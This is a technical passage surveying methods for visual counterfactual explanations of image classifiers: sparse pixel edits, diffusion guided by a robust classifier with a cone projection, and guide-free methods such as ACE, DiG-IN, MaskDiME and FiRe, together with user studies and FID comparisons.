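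| Share of positive answers | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Meaningful features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The l1.5 edits were more subtle than the l2 edits (p = 0.00005) and somewhat more realistic (p = 0.02), with no clear difference in meaningful features (p = 0.6). The test treats all answers as independent, although the same 18 people gave them, so the realism result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The subtlety result is much stronger and matches the purpose of the l1.5 distance.

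In most of their answers, the volunteers did not call even the l1.5 edits realistic, and in more than a third they found no meaningful features in them. Unlike the viewers in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, the volunteers also knew the target class, which makes its features easier to see. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a later study with 20 users and 44 edits, which also included diffusion-based pictures. The figures for l1.5 edits were lower in that study, at 24.6% realistic and 48.4% meaningful.

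The best distance also depends on the kind of image. *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* (Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to photographs of the retina, using the average of an ordinary and a robust classifier. The l1.5 edits looked like cartoons, while the more widely spread l4 edits looked much more natural, plausibly because signs of the disease can appear in many places on the retina. For one diseased eye, l4 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 raised the probability of "healthy" to 74%, 95%, 99% and 100%, and the edits covered larger and larger areas of damage. But the method often hid the damage behind artificial blood vessels. The researchers still see a use for exaggerated edits, as caricatures of the features the classifier associates with the disease.

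Specialists can usually tell these images from real ones. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko et al., 2025), six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers viewed sets of three retinal images, two real and one generated. The ophthalmologists picked out the sparse l4 counterfactuals 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. Typical signs were wave patterns around the damage and unnatural lines. An edit that looks artificial can still show which features affect the classifier, but it should not be presented as a picture of what the patient's eye would look like.

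### Recognising a failed edit

Some edits fail only because the budget is too small. Boreiko and colleagues could not turn a black and white soccer ball into a tennis ball with an l1.5 budget of 100. The calibrated probability stayed below 80%, whereas successful edits typically reach 97% or more. Changing a white pixel to pure yellow means lowering its blue value from 1 to 0, and a budget of 100 allows 1,000 such changes, since 100 to the power 1.5 is 1,000. If the ball covered 10,000 pixels, all of them white, the change would need a budget of about 464, and black pixels need even more.

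A low probability is therefore a useful warning, but the picture can still be bad when the probability is high. The following signs help find the cause of a problem.

| What the picture shows | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Few target features and a low probability | Budget too small or target class too distant | A larger budget or a closer class |
| Some target features on the old object, such as digits on a compass that should become a digital watch | Budget too small to replace the object | A larger budget |
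| The new object painted over the old one, such as a crutch over a flagpole | No natural place for the new object | Another photograph |
| Coloured dots, or changes all over the background | Unsuitable distance | l1.5, or another p above 1 |
| A high probability but no visible features | Classifier not robust enough | The readability check described earlier |
| A high probability and clear but unrelated features, such as a cage for "white shark" | Possibly a spurious feature | A separate test of that feature |

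One of the two worst results in the study with 18 volunteers was an attempt to turn a paddle into a bearskin, the tall fur hat that some soldiers wear. The attempt failed with all three distances, which Boreiko and colleagues attribute to the budget.

If a larger budget does not help, the cause is harder to identify. The classifier may never have learned what the target class looks like, or the search may have missed a suitable image. The problem has many local maxima, and Augustin and colleagues note that solving it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The search returns the best image it has found, which may not be the best in the allowed region.

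Boreiko and colleagues argue that meaningless counterfactuals reflect the imperfections of classifiers rather than a failure of the method. This is convincing only when the search has come close to the optimum. In research on robustness, weak searches have often missed adversarial examples and so made classifiers look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers with stronger attacks, and in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10% for 13 classifiers.

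Searching at several budgets gives a simple check on the search. Every image allowed under a budget of 50 is also allowed under a budget of 100 with the same distance measure, so the highest possible target probability cannot fall as the budget grows. If the program finds 90% at 50 but only 80% at 100, the second search missed a better image. Starting the second search from the first result and keeping the best image found prevents this.

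Another check is to run the search for more rounds and from more random starts. If this raises the probability substantially or brings out new features, the first search was too weak. If several starts and a different algorithm all give similar results, the classifier is more likely to have a gap in what it has learned. This isn't proof, because all these searches follow the same gradients and may miss the same solutions.

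The same caution applies to features missing from a successful edit. If a cheetah edit has spots but no dark lines on the face, the classifier may still use those lines. Adding spots may have raised the probability more for the same budget.

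## Explaining an ordinary classifier with a diffusion model and a robust guide

The pixel edits of the previous section explain only robust classifiers. If the classifier in use is an ordinary one, which is usually more accurate, the same search returns noise. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko, Croce and Hein (2022) combined three networks to solve this problem: the explained classifier, a diffusion model that keeps the picture realistic, and a robust guide classifier whose gradient contributes visible features. To make a counterfactual, the program follows these steps:

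1. Add noise to the original photograph up to step 100 of a 200-step process.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image behind the noise.
3. Compute three gradients on this estimate: the explained classifier's and the guide's for the target class, and that of the distance to the original.
4. Combine the two classifier gradients by a cone projection, described below.
5. Shift the diffusion model's proposal for the next, slightly less noisy image, and draw that image at random around the shifted proposal.
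6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left, which takes 100 rounds.

If the explained classifier is itself robust, the program needs no guide and skips the cone projection.

### Starting from a half-noised photograph

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually buries an image in random noise. The noisy image at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise

where x₀ is the original, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 during the process. The halfway image is noisier than it sounds. With a common noise schedule, it consists of 0.28 times the original plus 0.96 times noise. Broad shapes and colours survive, but fine details such as spots or fur are mostly lost, and the diffusion model has to draw them again.

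The starting step therefore limits how much the picture can change. The researchers compared starts at a quarter, half and three quarters of the process, and judged half the best compromise between closeness to the original, realism and visible class features. When they turned a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat, the target probability reached 99% with the half and three-quarter starts, but only 76% with the quarter start.

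The method uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs without class labels. A model trained with labels could generate a cheetah from the label alone, regardless of what the explained classifier responds to. Without labels, information about the target class can only come from the classifiers.

Even when trained without labels, the diffusion model can influence which features appear in the image. Once the noisy image contains a few spots, it may complete a cheetah's coat by itself. The training images also matter. If a sign of disease is rare in them, the diffusion model will probably draw it badly or not at all, even if the classifier depends on it. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, applied the method to photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. In their main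 set of training photographs, 82% showed healthy eyes and only about 1% showed either of the two most advanced stages of diabetic retinopathy. They added 2,631 photographs, mostly of diseased eyes, and used the diseased ones more often in training.

### Gradients on the clean-image estimate

An ordinary classifier has not learned to recognise half-noised photographs, so its gradients on them are unreliable. The program therefore removes the predicted noise in a single step and gives the result to the classifier:

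x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · predicted noise) / √aₜ

The early estimates are rough. If a pixel value is 0.6 and the noise added to it is 0.5, the halfway image has the value 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65. If the diffusion model predicts the noise as 0.45, the estimate is about 0.77 instead of 0.6. Near the end of the process, when aₜ is 0.95, the same error shifts the estimate by only about 0.01.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how much this step contributes. They edited 300 photographs from six ImageNet classes and counted how often the explained classifier assigned the result to the target class. When they fed the noisy images directly to the classifiers, the rate fell from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network, and from 90% to 35% for Swin, a large transformer. It stayed at 84% for a robust ResNet-50 and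 also did not change for a network trained on noisy images.

The step needs a lot of memory. To compute how a change to the noisy image would affect the classifier's output, the program must trace the gradient back through the diffusion model as well as the classifier. Väth and colleagues used four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and had to dedicate one to ConvNeXt.

### Fixed weights for the target and the original

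In each round, the diffusion model outputs an average m for the next image and a variance S for each pixel value. Standard classifier guidance shifts this average by S times the gradient of the target's log-probability. A counterfactual also needs a term that pulls the image back towards the original, but as the previous section described, a weight that suits one image may not suit another.

Blended Diffusion, an image editor by Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried, illustrates the problem. It normally changes a chosen region of a picture, but the researchers adapted it to whole images for comparison. They kept its classifier weight at 10 and raised its distance weight from 100 to 1,000. When they edited a picture of a weasel, the probability of "guinea pig" fell from 86% to 5%, and when they edited one of a lynx, the probability of "cheetah" rose from 67% to 77%.

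Their own method rescales both gradients to length 1 before weighting them:

g = 0.1 · c/|c| − 0.15 · d/|d|

new average = m + S · |m| · g

Here c is the classifier gradient after any cone projection, and d is the gradient of the l1 distance between the original image and the clean-image estimate. The length |m| scales the shift to the size of the proposed image. The researchers used a classifier weight of 0.1 and a distance weight of 0.15 for all images and classifiers. They tried distance weights from 0.05 to 0.25, which all gave meaningful features, and chose 0.15 to balance closeness to the original with realism.

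Rescaling also makes the program keep adding evidence for the target after the decision has flipped, as in the pixel search. With two classes, the gradient of log p is proportional to 1 − p, so without rescaling the pull towards the target would be 99 times weaker at a probability of 99% than at 1%. With rescaling, the pull is equally strong at both.

The shift is only approximately correct because it relies on the classifier and distance terms being close to linear over one denoising step. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to verify.

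### The cone projection

Even this procedure fails with an ordinary classifier. When the researchers tried to turn a ladybug into a weevil using Swin alone, the probability of "weevil" reached 99% but the picture hardly changed. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* reports the same failure when the program also averages the gradients over altered copies of the image. The diffusion model apparently does not remove the adversarial changes, perhaps because the classifier's gradient adds new ones until the last step.

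The researchers therefore brought in the gradient of a guide, the ResNet-50 that Boreiko and colleagues had fine-tuned for several norms. Let v be the explained classifier's gradient and w the guide's, both rescaled to length 1. The cone contains all directions within 30 degrees of v. If w lies inside the cone, the program uses w unchanged. Otherwise, it takes the part of w perpendicular to v, rescales it to length 1 and calls it w⊥. It then computes

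u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥ ≈ 0.87 v + 0.50 w⊥

projection = (u · w) u

The direction u lies on the edge of the cone nearest the guide's gradient. Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular, with v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). Then u = (0.87, 0.50) and u · w = 0.50, so the projection of w onto u is (0.43, 0.25). The update rescales this to length 1, which gives (0.87, 0.50) again. The step therefore has a component of 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and a perpendicular component of 0.50, which comes entirely from the guide.

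Farid and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 images, and found that about 97.73% of the angles exceeded 60 degrees, so the program hardly ever uses the guide's gradient unchanged. They attribute the large angles to the number of dimensions. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and two random directions in such a space are almost always within one degree of perpendicular.

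The printed formula for the projection does not guarantee a direction that raises the explained classifier's score, although the researchers state that it always does for any cone angle below 90 degrees. Outside the cone, the factor u · w equals cos(θ − 30°), where θ is the angle between the two gradients, so it is positive only if θ is below 120 degrees.

| Angle between the gradients | Factor u · w | Component along v after rescaling |
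|---|---|---|
| 20° | not used | 0.94 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 119° | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 121° | −0.02 | −0.87 |
| 150° | −0.50 | −0.87 |

At exactly 120 degrees, the projection is zero and the program cannot rescale it. Beyond that, the step reverses and lowers the explained classifier's score. A true projection onto the cone would return zero for all these angles. A simple fix is to leave out the factor u · w, since rescaling removes its size anyway. The step is then always u, which has a component of 0.87 along v. Such large angles are probably rare, so the error may have had little effect on the published pictures, but an implementation should handle them.

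Even with the repair, the guarantee covers only the classifier's part of a very small step. The distance term has the larger weight, and the full step can still lower the score if that term points strongly enough against v.

### How wide the cone has to be

A wider cone lets the step deviate more from the explained classifier's gradient. The researchers varied the angle from 1 to 50 degrees, with ConvNeXt as the explained classifier, and judged the pictures by eye. The table lists the two components of the step when the gradients are perpendicular.

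| Cone angle | Along the explained classifier's gradient | From the guide | Class features in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.00 | 0.02 | Often none |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | Often none |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | In all images |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.77 | In all images |

An angle of 30 degrees was chosen because it was enough to produce class features while staying close to the gradient of the classifier being explained.

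The results also suggest that the visible features, such as stripes or spots, come mainly from the guide. At 15 degrees, the step follows the explained classifier's gradient almost completely, and the pictures often show nothing of the target class. The features appear reliably only when the guide's component is about twice as large. A component of 0.87 therefore does not mean that 87% of what a viewer sees comes from the explained classifier. Most of that component may be noise that changes the score without changing the picture much.

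Väth and colleagues tested the cone by removing it and using only the explained classifier's gradient. They also measured oracle accuracy, which is how often a separate classifier assigns the edited image to the target class. In the table, the separate classifier is Swin when ConvNeXt is being explained and ConvNeXt otherwise.

| Explained classifier | Reaches target, with cone | Reaches target, no cone | Oracle accuracy, with cone | Oracle accuracy, no cone |
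|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 54% | 20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 64% | 28% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 38% | 8% |
| Random weights | 0% | 0% | 17% | 1% |

Without the cone, the explained classifier still assigned most edited images to the target class, but the separate classifier did so for few of them, as expected of adversarial examples. With the cone, other classifiers recognised the target class much more often, although Swin still failed to recognise it in almost half of the ConvNeXt edits. Väth and colleagues conclude that the method still often produces adversarial examples for ordinary classifiers, which is plausible when most of each step follows an ordinary classifier's gradient.

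ConvNeXt assigned 17% of the counterfactuals made for the network with random weights to the target class, even though that network has learned nothing about any class. The share fell to 1% without the cone, so the guide must have supplied the features. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every picture that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the pictures made for the random network, but would keep any picture in which the visible features come from the guide and adversarial noise changes the explained classifier's decision.

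The cone also does not help every classifier. For SimCLR, a network that learns its features largely without labels, 45% of the edits reached the target class with the cone and 57% without it. Väth and colleagues suspect that SimCLR's gradients often differ so much from the guide's that a compromise between them is not useful.

### Comparison with sparse edits and Blended Diffusion

The main comparison in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* uses the robust ResNet-50 for all three methods and leaves out the cone, because sparse l1.5 edits need a robust classifier. The results therefore show what a diffusion model adds to a robust classifier, but not how well the method explains an ordinary one.

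To compare realism, the researchers designed a crossover version of FID. Ordinary FID favours methods that leave the photographs unchanged, and split FID only partly corrects this. The crossover version works as follows:

1. Divide the ImageNet classes into two sets, A and B, so that each group of related classes has members in both. Cougars might be in A and cheetahs in B.
2. Edit the test photographs of A towards related classes in B, and those of B towards related classes in A.
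3. Compare the edited images whose targets are in B with real training photographs of the classes in B. Do the same for A, and average the two scores.

An unedited photograph of a cougar now worsens a method's score, because the program compares it with photographs of cheetahs and other classes in B. The researchers scored the original photographs in this way and obtained an FID of 41.5. All three methods scored better, so they all moved the images towards the target classes.

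| Measure | Diffusion method | Sparse l1.5 edits | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover FID (lower is better) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean target probability | 93.2% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| l1 distance | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
| l1.5 distance | 293 | 139 | 722 |
| l2 distance | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| LPIPS distance | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The diffusion method produced the most realistic images at almost the same target probability as the sparse edits. But its edits were about twice as large, even though the sparse edits had the researchers' largest budget, 150. Part of the better FID may come from these larger changes, since the crossover score improves as images move further towards the target class. A method that replaced every cougar with an unrelated photograph of a cheetah would score very well, so the score has to be read together with the distances.

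The researchers also compared the three methods in the user study mentioned in the previous section, in which 20 volunteers judged 44 edits. The three questions were the same as in the earlier study of sparse edits.

| Share of positive answers | Diffusion method | Sparse l1.5 edits | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
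| Subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion had the worst FID, but viewers called more of its images realistic than any other method's. The realism question did not cover whether the target class was visible, so viewers could call an unchanged photograph realistic. For example, Blended Diffusion was supposed to turn a siamang, a black gibbon, into a gorilla, but it left the picture essentially unchanged. The result looked realistic to 80% of the volunteers, and only 20% found meaningful features of a gorilla.

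The diffusion method's advantage in meaningful features is therefore the more relevant result. The method clearly improves on sparse edits, but the volunteers still called only about a third of its pictures realistic. They also knew the target class, as in the earlier study.

### Results for ordinary classifiers

The researchers mainly present examples for ordinary classifiers. They used the cone with three accurate networks, Swin, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, and obtained target probabilities above 90% in most of the cases they show. When they turned a mosque into a stupa or a church, the edits for all three classifiers concentrated on the roof and towers, which the researchers suggest are the most important features for the classifiers. But they made all three sets of pictures with the same guide, so the agreement could also reflect what the guide has learned. In their examples, replacing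 the guide changed the pictures only slightly (discussed in a later section). They also used the method to look for spurious features, such as flowers for the class "bee".

Farid and colleagues later tested the method, with the cone, on an ordinary ResNet-50. It changed the decision to the target class in 99.6% of cases, with an FID of 15.1. Sparse edits reached 83.8% and an FID of 22.44, but for a different classifier, a robust ResNet-50. Farid and colleagues advise caution with both results. In their examples, pictures made with the cone looked very similar to those made with the guide alone. A high success rate shows that the explained classifier assigns the picture to the target class, but not that the classifier's own features shaped the picture.

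Ilanchezian and colleagues chose the cone because their robust classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary ones, and they wanted to explain the more accurate classifier while using the robust one's gradients. The method could add signs of disease to healthy retinas and remove them from diseased ones. In a test, ophthalmologists and AI experts found the results significantly more realistic than sparse edits and could not distinguish them from real images. The method removes the obvious artefacts of the earlier retinal edits, but the added realism also makes a misleading picture harder to recognise.

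They trained their guide for retinal photographs with an l2 radius of only 0.01, far below the 1.75 to 5.25 suggested earlier for images of this size. But it began as a network already trained robustly on ImageNet, and may have kept some of that network's readable gradients. They trained the guide for the cross-sectional scans from random weights, with a radius of 0.5.

### Failures and cost

The researchers describe two common failures. Some pictures are blurry, which they attribute to the diffusion model because Blended Diffusion has the same problem. Others fail because the original looks too different from the target class. Väth and colleagues confirmed the second problem when they replaced each closely related target with ten others, many of them unrelated to the original. The share of edits that reached the target fell from 95% to 72% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 55% for Swin. Farid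 and colleagues add that the method sometimes changes the whole picture, so a viewer cannot tell which change mattered. In one example, it turned a barn into a planetarium.

Each round draws the next image at random, so the program can make several counterfactuals from one photograph. In the published examples, different random seeds gave only subtle variations. Running a few seeds is still useful because a feature that appears with every seed is stronger evidence about the classifier than one that appears only once.

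On a Tesla V100, a graphics processor common at the time, generating six pictures took three minutes without the cone and five minutes with it, or about 50 seconds per picture. Applying the method to a new kind of image also requires a diffusion model and a robust classifier trained on the same or very similar data. If the training data are private or robust training works poorly, there may be no suitable guide, which is one reason researchers soon looked for methods that don't need one.

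## Methods that replace the robust guide

Since 2023, several groups have kept the diffusion model but dropped the robust guide described in the previous section. Their methods need another way to stop the search from flipping the classifier's decision with invisible changes, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

### Filtering the image before classification

Jeanneret and colleagues place a diffusion model between the edited image and the classifier. Their method, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE), solves

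minimise over x:  L(k, f(F(x))) + λ · d(x₀, x)

where F adds noise to the image and then removes it with the diffusion model. Apart from F, this is the usual counterfactual objective. A perturbation of less than one grey level mostly vanishes in the noise and no longer lowers the loss, while a change of shape or colour survives. The classifier's weights stay the same.

The search takes 50 steps of projected gradient descent, and each step needs a gradient through the whole denoising run. The researchers shorten the run to reduce the computation. For small face photographs, they divide the diffusion process into 50 steps and add noise only up to step 5. With the common noise schedule mentioned earlier, the noisy image is then about 0.95 times the original plus 0.32 times noise. This is enough noise to mask an invisible perturbation, but probably too little for the diffusion model to redraw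 a whole animal.

The filter also alters details irrelevant to the decision, such as the hairstyle in an edit that should only add a smile. A second stage therefore marks the areas that differ most from the original, redraws only those with the diffusion model, and restores the rest.

ACE works well for small changes to faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, its smile edits had an FID of 1.27 with an l1 penalty, compared with 3.17 for DiME, an earlier diffusion method. It is less reliable when the edit must be large. In an ImageNet comparison by Farid and colleagues, the l1 version changed an ordinary ResNet-50's decision between "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) in only 47% of cases, and the l2 version in 81%. For cheetahs and cougars, the rates were 77% and 95%.

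### Agreement with a generative model

Farid and colleagues use a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. An autoencoder compresses the image and turns the result back into pixels. Without the diffusion model, a gradient search in the compressed space still produced only imperceptible adversarial changes. Adding the diffusion model made the changes more meaningful, and a "consensus" filter removes much of the remaining noise.

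The filter uses the same reference direction as Ganz and colleagues, which is the difference between a diffusion model's predictions with and without the target class. At each location in the compressed image, it measures the angle between this direction and the explained classifier's gradient, and sets the gradient to zero if the angle exceeds about 50 degrees.

Unlike the cone projection, the filter never inserts another network's gradient, but it does let some noise through. In the text-guided version, each location has four values, and two random directions in four dimensions lie within 50 degrees of each other about 12% of the time. More seriously, the filter can delete the feature a developer is looking for. If the classifier relies on a watermark that the diffusion model does not associate with the class, the two gradients will probably point in different directions there, and the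 watermark will not appear.

On 10,000 ImageNet images, the method without the filter changed an ordinary ResNet-50's decision in 98.4% of cases, with an FID of 21.70. With the filter and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet labels, the rate fell to 83.1% and the FID improved to 14.03. The rate probably fell partly because some of the successes without the filter were adversarial examples.

Farid and colleagues also tested the 2022 guided method on this classifier, but the published results conflict. In one set, the guided method has the 99.6% success rate and FID of 15.1 reported in the previous section, and in another it has 84.0% and 23.94. The text-guided version of their own method, whose diffusion model had not seen ImageNet, reached 84.4% and 21.0, which is clearly worse than the first set and slightly better than the second. It took 39 seconds per picture on an RTX 3090 graphics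 processor, compared with about 52 for the guided method and 184 for ACE.

The classifier and generator can also be linked more closely. In Diff-SCM, an earlier method that Farid and colleagues describe, the two networks share an encoder, the part that turns an image into features, so the generator works only with that classifier.

### Searching through the generator's inputs: DiG-IN

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, never adjust the pixels directly. They adjust the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, so every candidate image is one that Stable Diffusion can generate. To turn a photograph of a dog into one of a cat, the program follows these steps:

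1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach". The researchers wrote fewer than 30 sample captions by hand to set the format.
2. The program finds starting noise and text settings from which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph almost exactly.
3. It replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption and generates a new image. To preserve the layout, it reuses the original's attention maps, which link each word to places in the image.
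4. The maps for "dog" also show roughly where the animal is. The program picks five points there and passes them to a segmentation model, which outlines the animal.
5. Over 20 rounds, the program adjusts the starting noise and the text settings to raise the target probability while preserving the background.

The last step solves

maximise over n, c, e:  log p(k | x) − w₁ · |(1 − S′)(z − z₀)|² − w₂ · |(1 − S)(x − x₀)|²

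Here n is the starting noise, and c and e are numerical versions of the caption and an empty caption, with separate values for each denoising step. Stable Diffusion turns these inputs into a compressed image z, which a decoder turns into the picture x. z₀ is the compressed original image. The mask S is about 1 on the object and 0 on the background, and S′ is a smaller copy for the compressed image. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the same for all images and datasets.

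Changing a background value by 0.5 adds 0.25 w₂ to the penalty, but the same change on the animal adds nothing. Augustin and colleagues chose this penalty because an ordinary distance depends on the size of the object. A limit that suits a small bird would be too tight for a car that fills the picture. However, nothing in the objective keeps the change to the object small. In one failed example, the word swap altered a car's shape and position, and the search never restored them because the mask covered the car.

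Augustin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion itself usually prevented adversarial changes. For further protection, their method takes several random crops of each candidate image, adds Gaussian noise to them, and averages the classifier's loss over them, an approach close to randomized smoothing. They tested this with an ordinary vision transformer and a photograph of a house finch. The plain gradient for "goldfinch" was noisy and did not lie on the bird. Averaging over crops concentrated it on the bird, and a little noise helped further, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 made the gradient too coarse to use.

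The caption introduces cat features before the explained classifier has any influence, but the later search still matters. When the researchers turned a Walker hound into a redbone, another dog breed, changing the caption alone gave a target probability of 0%, and the search raised it to 99%. If the target is the correct class of a misclassified photograph, the caption already contains the target's name, so the program skips the word swap.

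### The user study

Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with the 2022 guided method on the same ordinary vision transformer. They drew 30 examples at random from more than 3,000 and asked 30 unpaid volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer saw between 1 and 30 examples, each showing the original photograph, both edits in random order, and four real pictures of the target class.

| Share of answers | DiG-IN | 2022 guided method |
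|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| Meaningful features of the target class | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| Changes mainly the object | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| Better overall | 59.5% | 18.1% |

In the remaining 22.5% of comparisons, volunteers rated the two edits as equally good. The gain in realism is much too large to dismiss, and the guided method scored no worse here than in its own study. But the researchers left out examples in which either method failed to reach a target probability of 80%, so the percentages describe only successful edits. Part of the gain probably comes from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on far more images than the older diffusion model. The volunteers judged only the pictures, so they could not tell whether the added features affected the vision transformer's output.

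DiG-IN needs no new training for a new dataset of natural images, and its experiments used identical settings for bird species, dishes, car models and faces. The 2022 method could not handle the birds, dishes or cars because no suitable robust classifier or diffusion model was available. But DiG-IN depends on what Stable Diffusion has learned. Stable Diffusion did not associate "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel and generated a person instead, and the search could not correct the mistake.

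Augustin and colleagues name heavy computation as a drawback. Stable Diffusion needs at least 20 denoising steps for a good picture, so 20 rounds require at least 400 steps, with a gradient computed through each. They suggest using faster versions of the model that need only one to eight steps.

### Restricting the edited region

A mask limits where the image may change, which also makes it harder to flip the decision with an invisible change. In the linear example at the start, changing every pixel value by 0.0033 was enough. If only 5% of the values may change, each has to change by about 0.066, or 17 grey levels, though less if those 5% are the most influential values. Such a change may still look like noise, so the following methods combine the mask with a generative model.

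Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, choose the region before the search. They compute a heat map of the areas that support the original class, keep those above a threshold of 0.5, and set the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. The pruned gradient still points towards the target, at less than 90 degrees to the full gradient, unless the gradient inside the region is zero. If g is the full gradient and h the part inside the region, then g · h = |h|², so the cosine of the angle between them is |h| / |g|. If the region contains a quarter of the gradient's squared norm, the angle is 60 degrees.

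A smaller region gives a larger angle and slower progress. When Luu and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the number of test images that reached the target fell from 100 out of 100 to 95. They consider slow progress useful up to a point, because the search takes more steps and changes the object more visibly.

The tests covered faces and three pairs of ImageNet classes. With an ordinary ResNet-50, between 98.5% and 100% of the ImageNet edits reached the target, and the FID was between 44.3 and 63.1. The guided method had FIDs above 120 in these tests, but it was used to explain a different classifier, Swin, so the difference may not come from the method. Each image took about 150 seconds.

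The mask can also change during the search. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recomputes it at every denoising step from the 5% or 10% of pixels where the explained classifier's gradient is largest. Outside the mask, it restores the original image with the appropriate amount of noise. A second, even smaller mask limits the changes in the clean-image estimate passed to the classifier.

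In tests on CelebA smiles, strong classifier guidance without a mask changed every decision but gave an FID of 15.94. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.21, and MaskDiME's changing mask lowered it to 0.71, with almost every decision still changed. MaskDiME was also more than 30 times as fast as DiME and used about a tenth of ACE's memory.

Guo and colleagues also tested two road-scene datasets and the same three ImageNet pairs. On ImageNet, at least 99.7% of edits reached the target, with FIDs from 32.5 to 37.4. RCSB, which also restricts the region it edits, produced more realistic images on all three pairs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can misplace the mask when there are many classes. This problem is fundamental, because Shah and colleagues showed that ordinary gradients can mark the wrong place.

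Guo and colleagues took the guided method's ImageNet figures from another paper, where its FID is 33.1 for sorrels and zebras. Luu and colleagues measured 124.9 for the same pair, a difference large enough to make rankings across papers almost meaningless.

In FiRe (2026), Zeng and colleagues removed the gradual denoising. The program adds a fixed amount of noise to the photograph and then revises the noisy image up to 15 times. After each revision, a generator predicts the clean image in a single step, and the classifier evaluates it. Once the program selects an area for editing, that area stays editable so that later revisions can finish the changes. The program stops when the probability of the target class reaches 85%.

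Early stopping, which the pixel search and the 2022 guided method lack, brings the result closer to the smallest change that alters the decision. On CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, FiRe changed 99.9% of smile decisions with or without early stopping, but early stopping lowered FID from 3.47 to 1.98. On chest X-rays, FiRe removed pacemakers and changed every decision, with an FID of 17.4 compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME.

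FiRe took 6.37 minutes for 1,000 CelebA pictures, about a third of MaskDiME's time. However, each dataset needs its own generator, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four GPUs. If a diffusion model for MaskDiME is already available, FiRe saves time overall only after roughly 100,000 pictures. Zeng and colleagues did not compare FiRe with a robust-guide method.

### What the methods add from outside the classifier

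Pictures made without a guide still contain information that does not come from the explained classifier. The table lists the main sources of this information and shows which methods researchers have compared with the 2022 guided method on the same ordinary classifier.

| Method | Added from outside | Same-classifier comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Diffusion model | Not in the tests on faces and road scenes |
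| Farid and colleagues | Diffusion model, target label or name | Yes, with conflicting figures |
| DiG-IN | Stable Diffusion, caption, target name, segmentation | Yes, in the user study |
| Luu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, target name | No, different classifiers |
| MaskDiME | Diffusion model, perceptual similarity measure | No, figures from another paper |
| FiRe | One-step generator, perceptual similarity measure | No |

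Giving the generator the target class's name is the most problematic addition, because the generator can draw the class from the name alone. ACE, MaskDiME and FiRe avoid this by using generators without class labels, as the 2022 method did.

### When a robust classifier is still the better choice

If the classifier is itself robust, the pixel search is usually the best choice, because no generator adds its own features. Unlike the methods above, the pixel search also enforces a hard limit on the size of the edit. A mask limits the area of a change but not its strength.

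A robust guide is worth training for an ordinary classifier when the images are specialised and there are many classes. Farid and colleagues warn that general diffusion models may work poorly on biomedical images, and a text-to-image model may not know the names of the classes. MaskDiME and FiRe don't need the names, but their masks depend on the ordinary classifier's gradients, which become less reliable with many classes. FiRe's results suggest that a guide is unnecessary for a yes-or-no decision about something small and local, such as a pacemaker.

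A robust classifier is also useful when developers suspect that the training data contains a spurious feature, such as a watermark. They can train one on the same data and use it to edit pixels directly, without a generator that might omit the watermark because it is not part of the class. If the watermark appears in the edited image, the robust classifier has learned to use it, but the developers still have to test whether the ordinary classifier does too.

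## Testing whether the picture shows the classifier or the image prior

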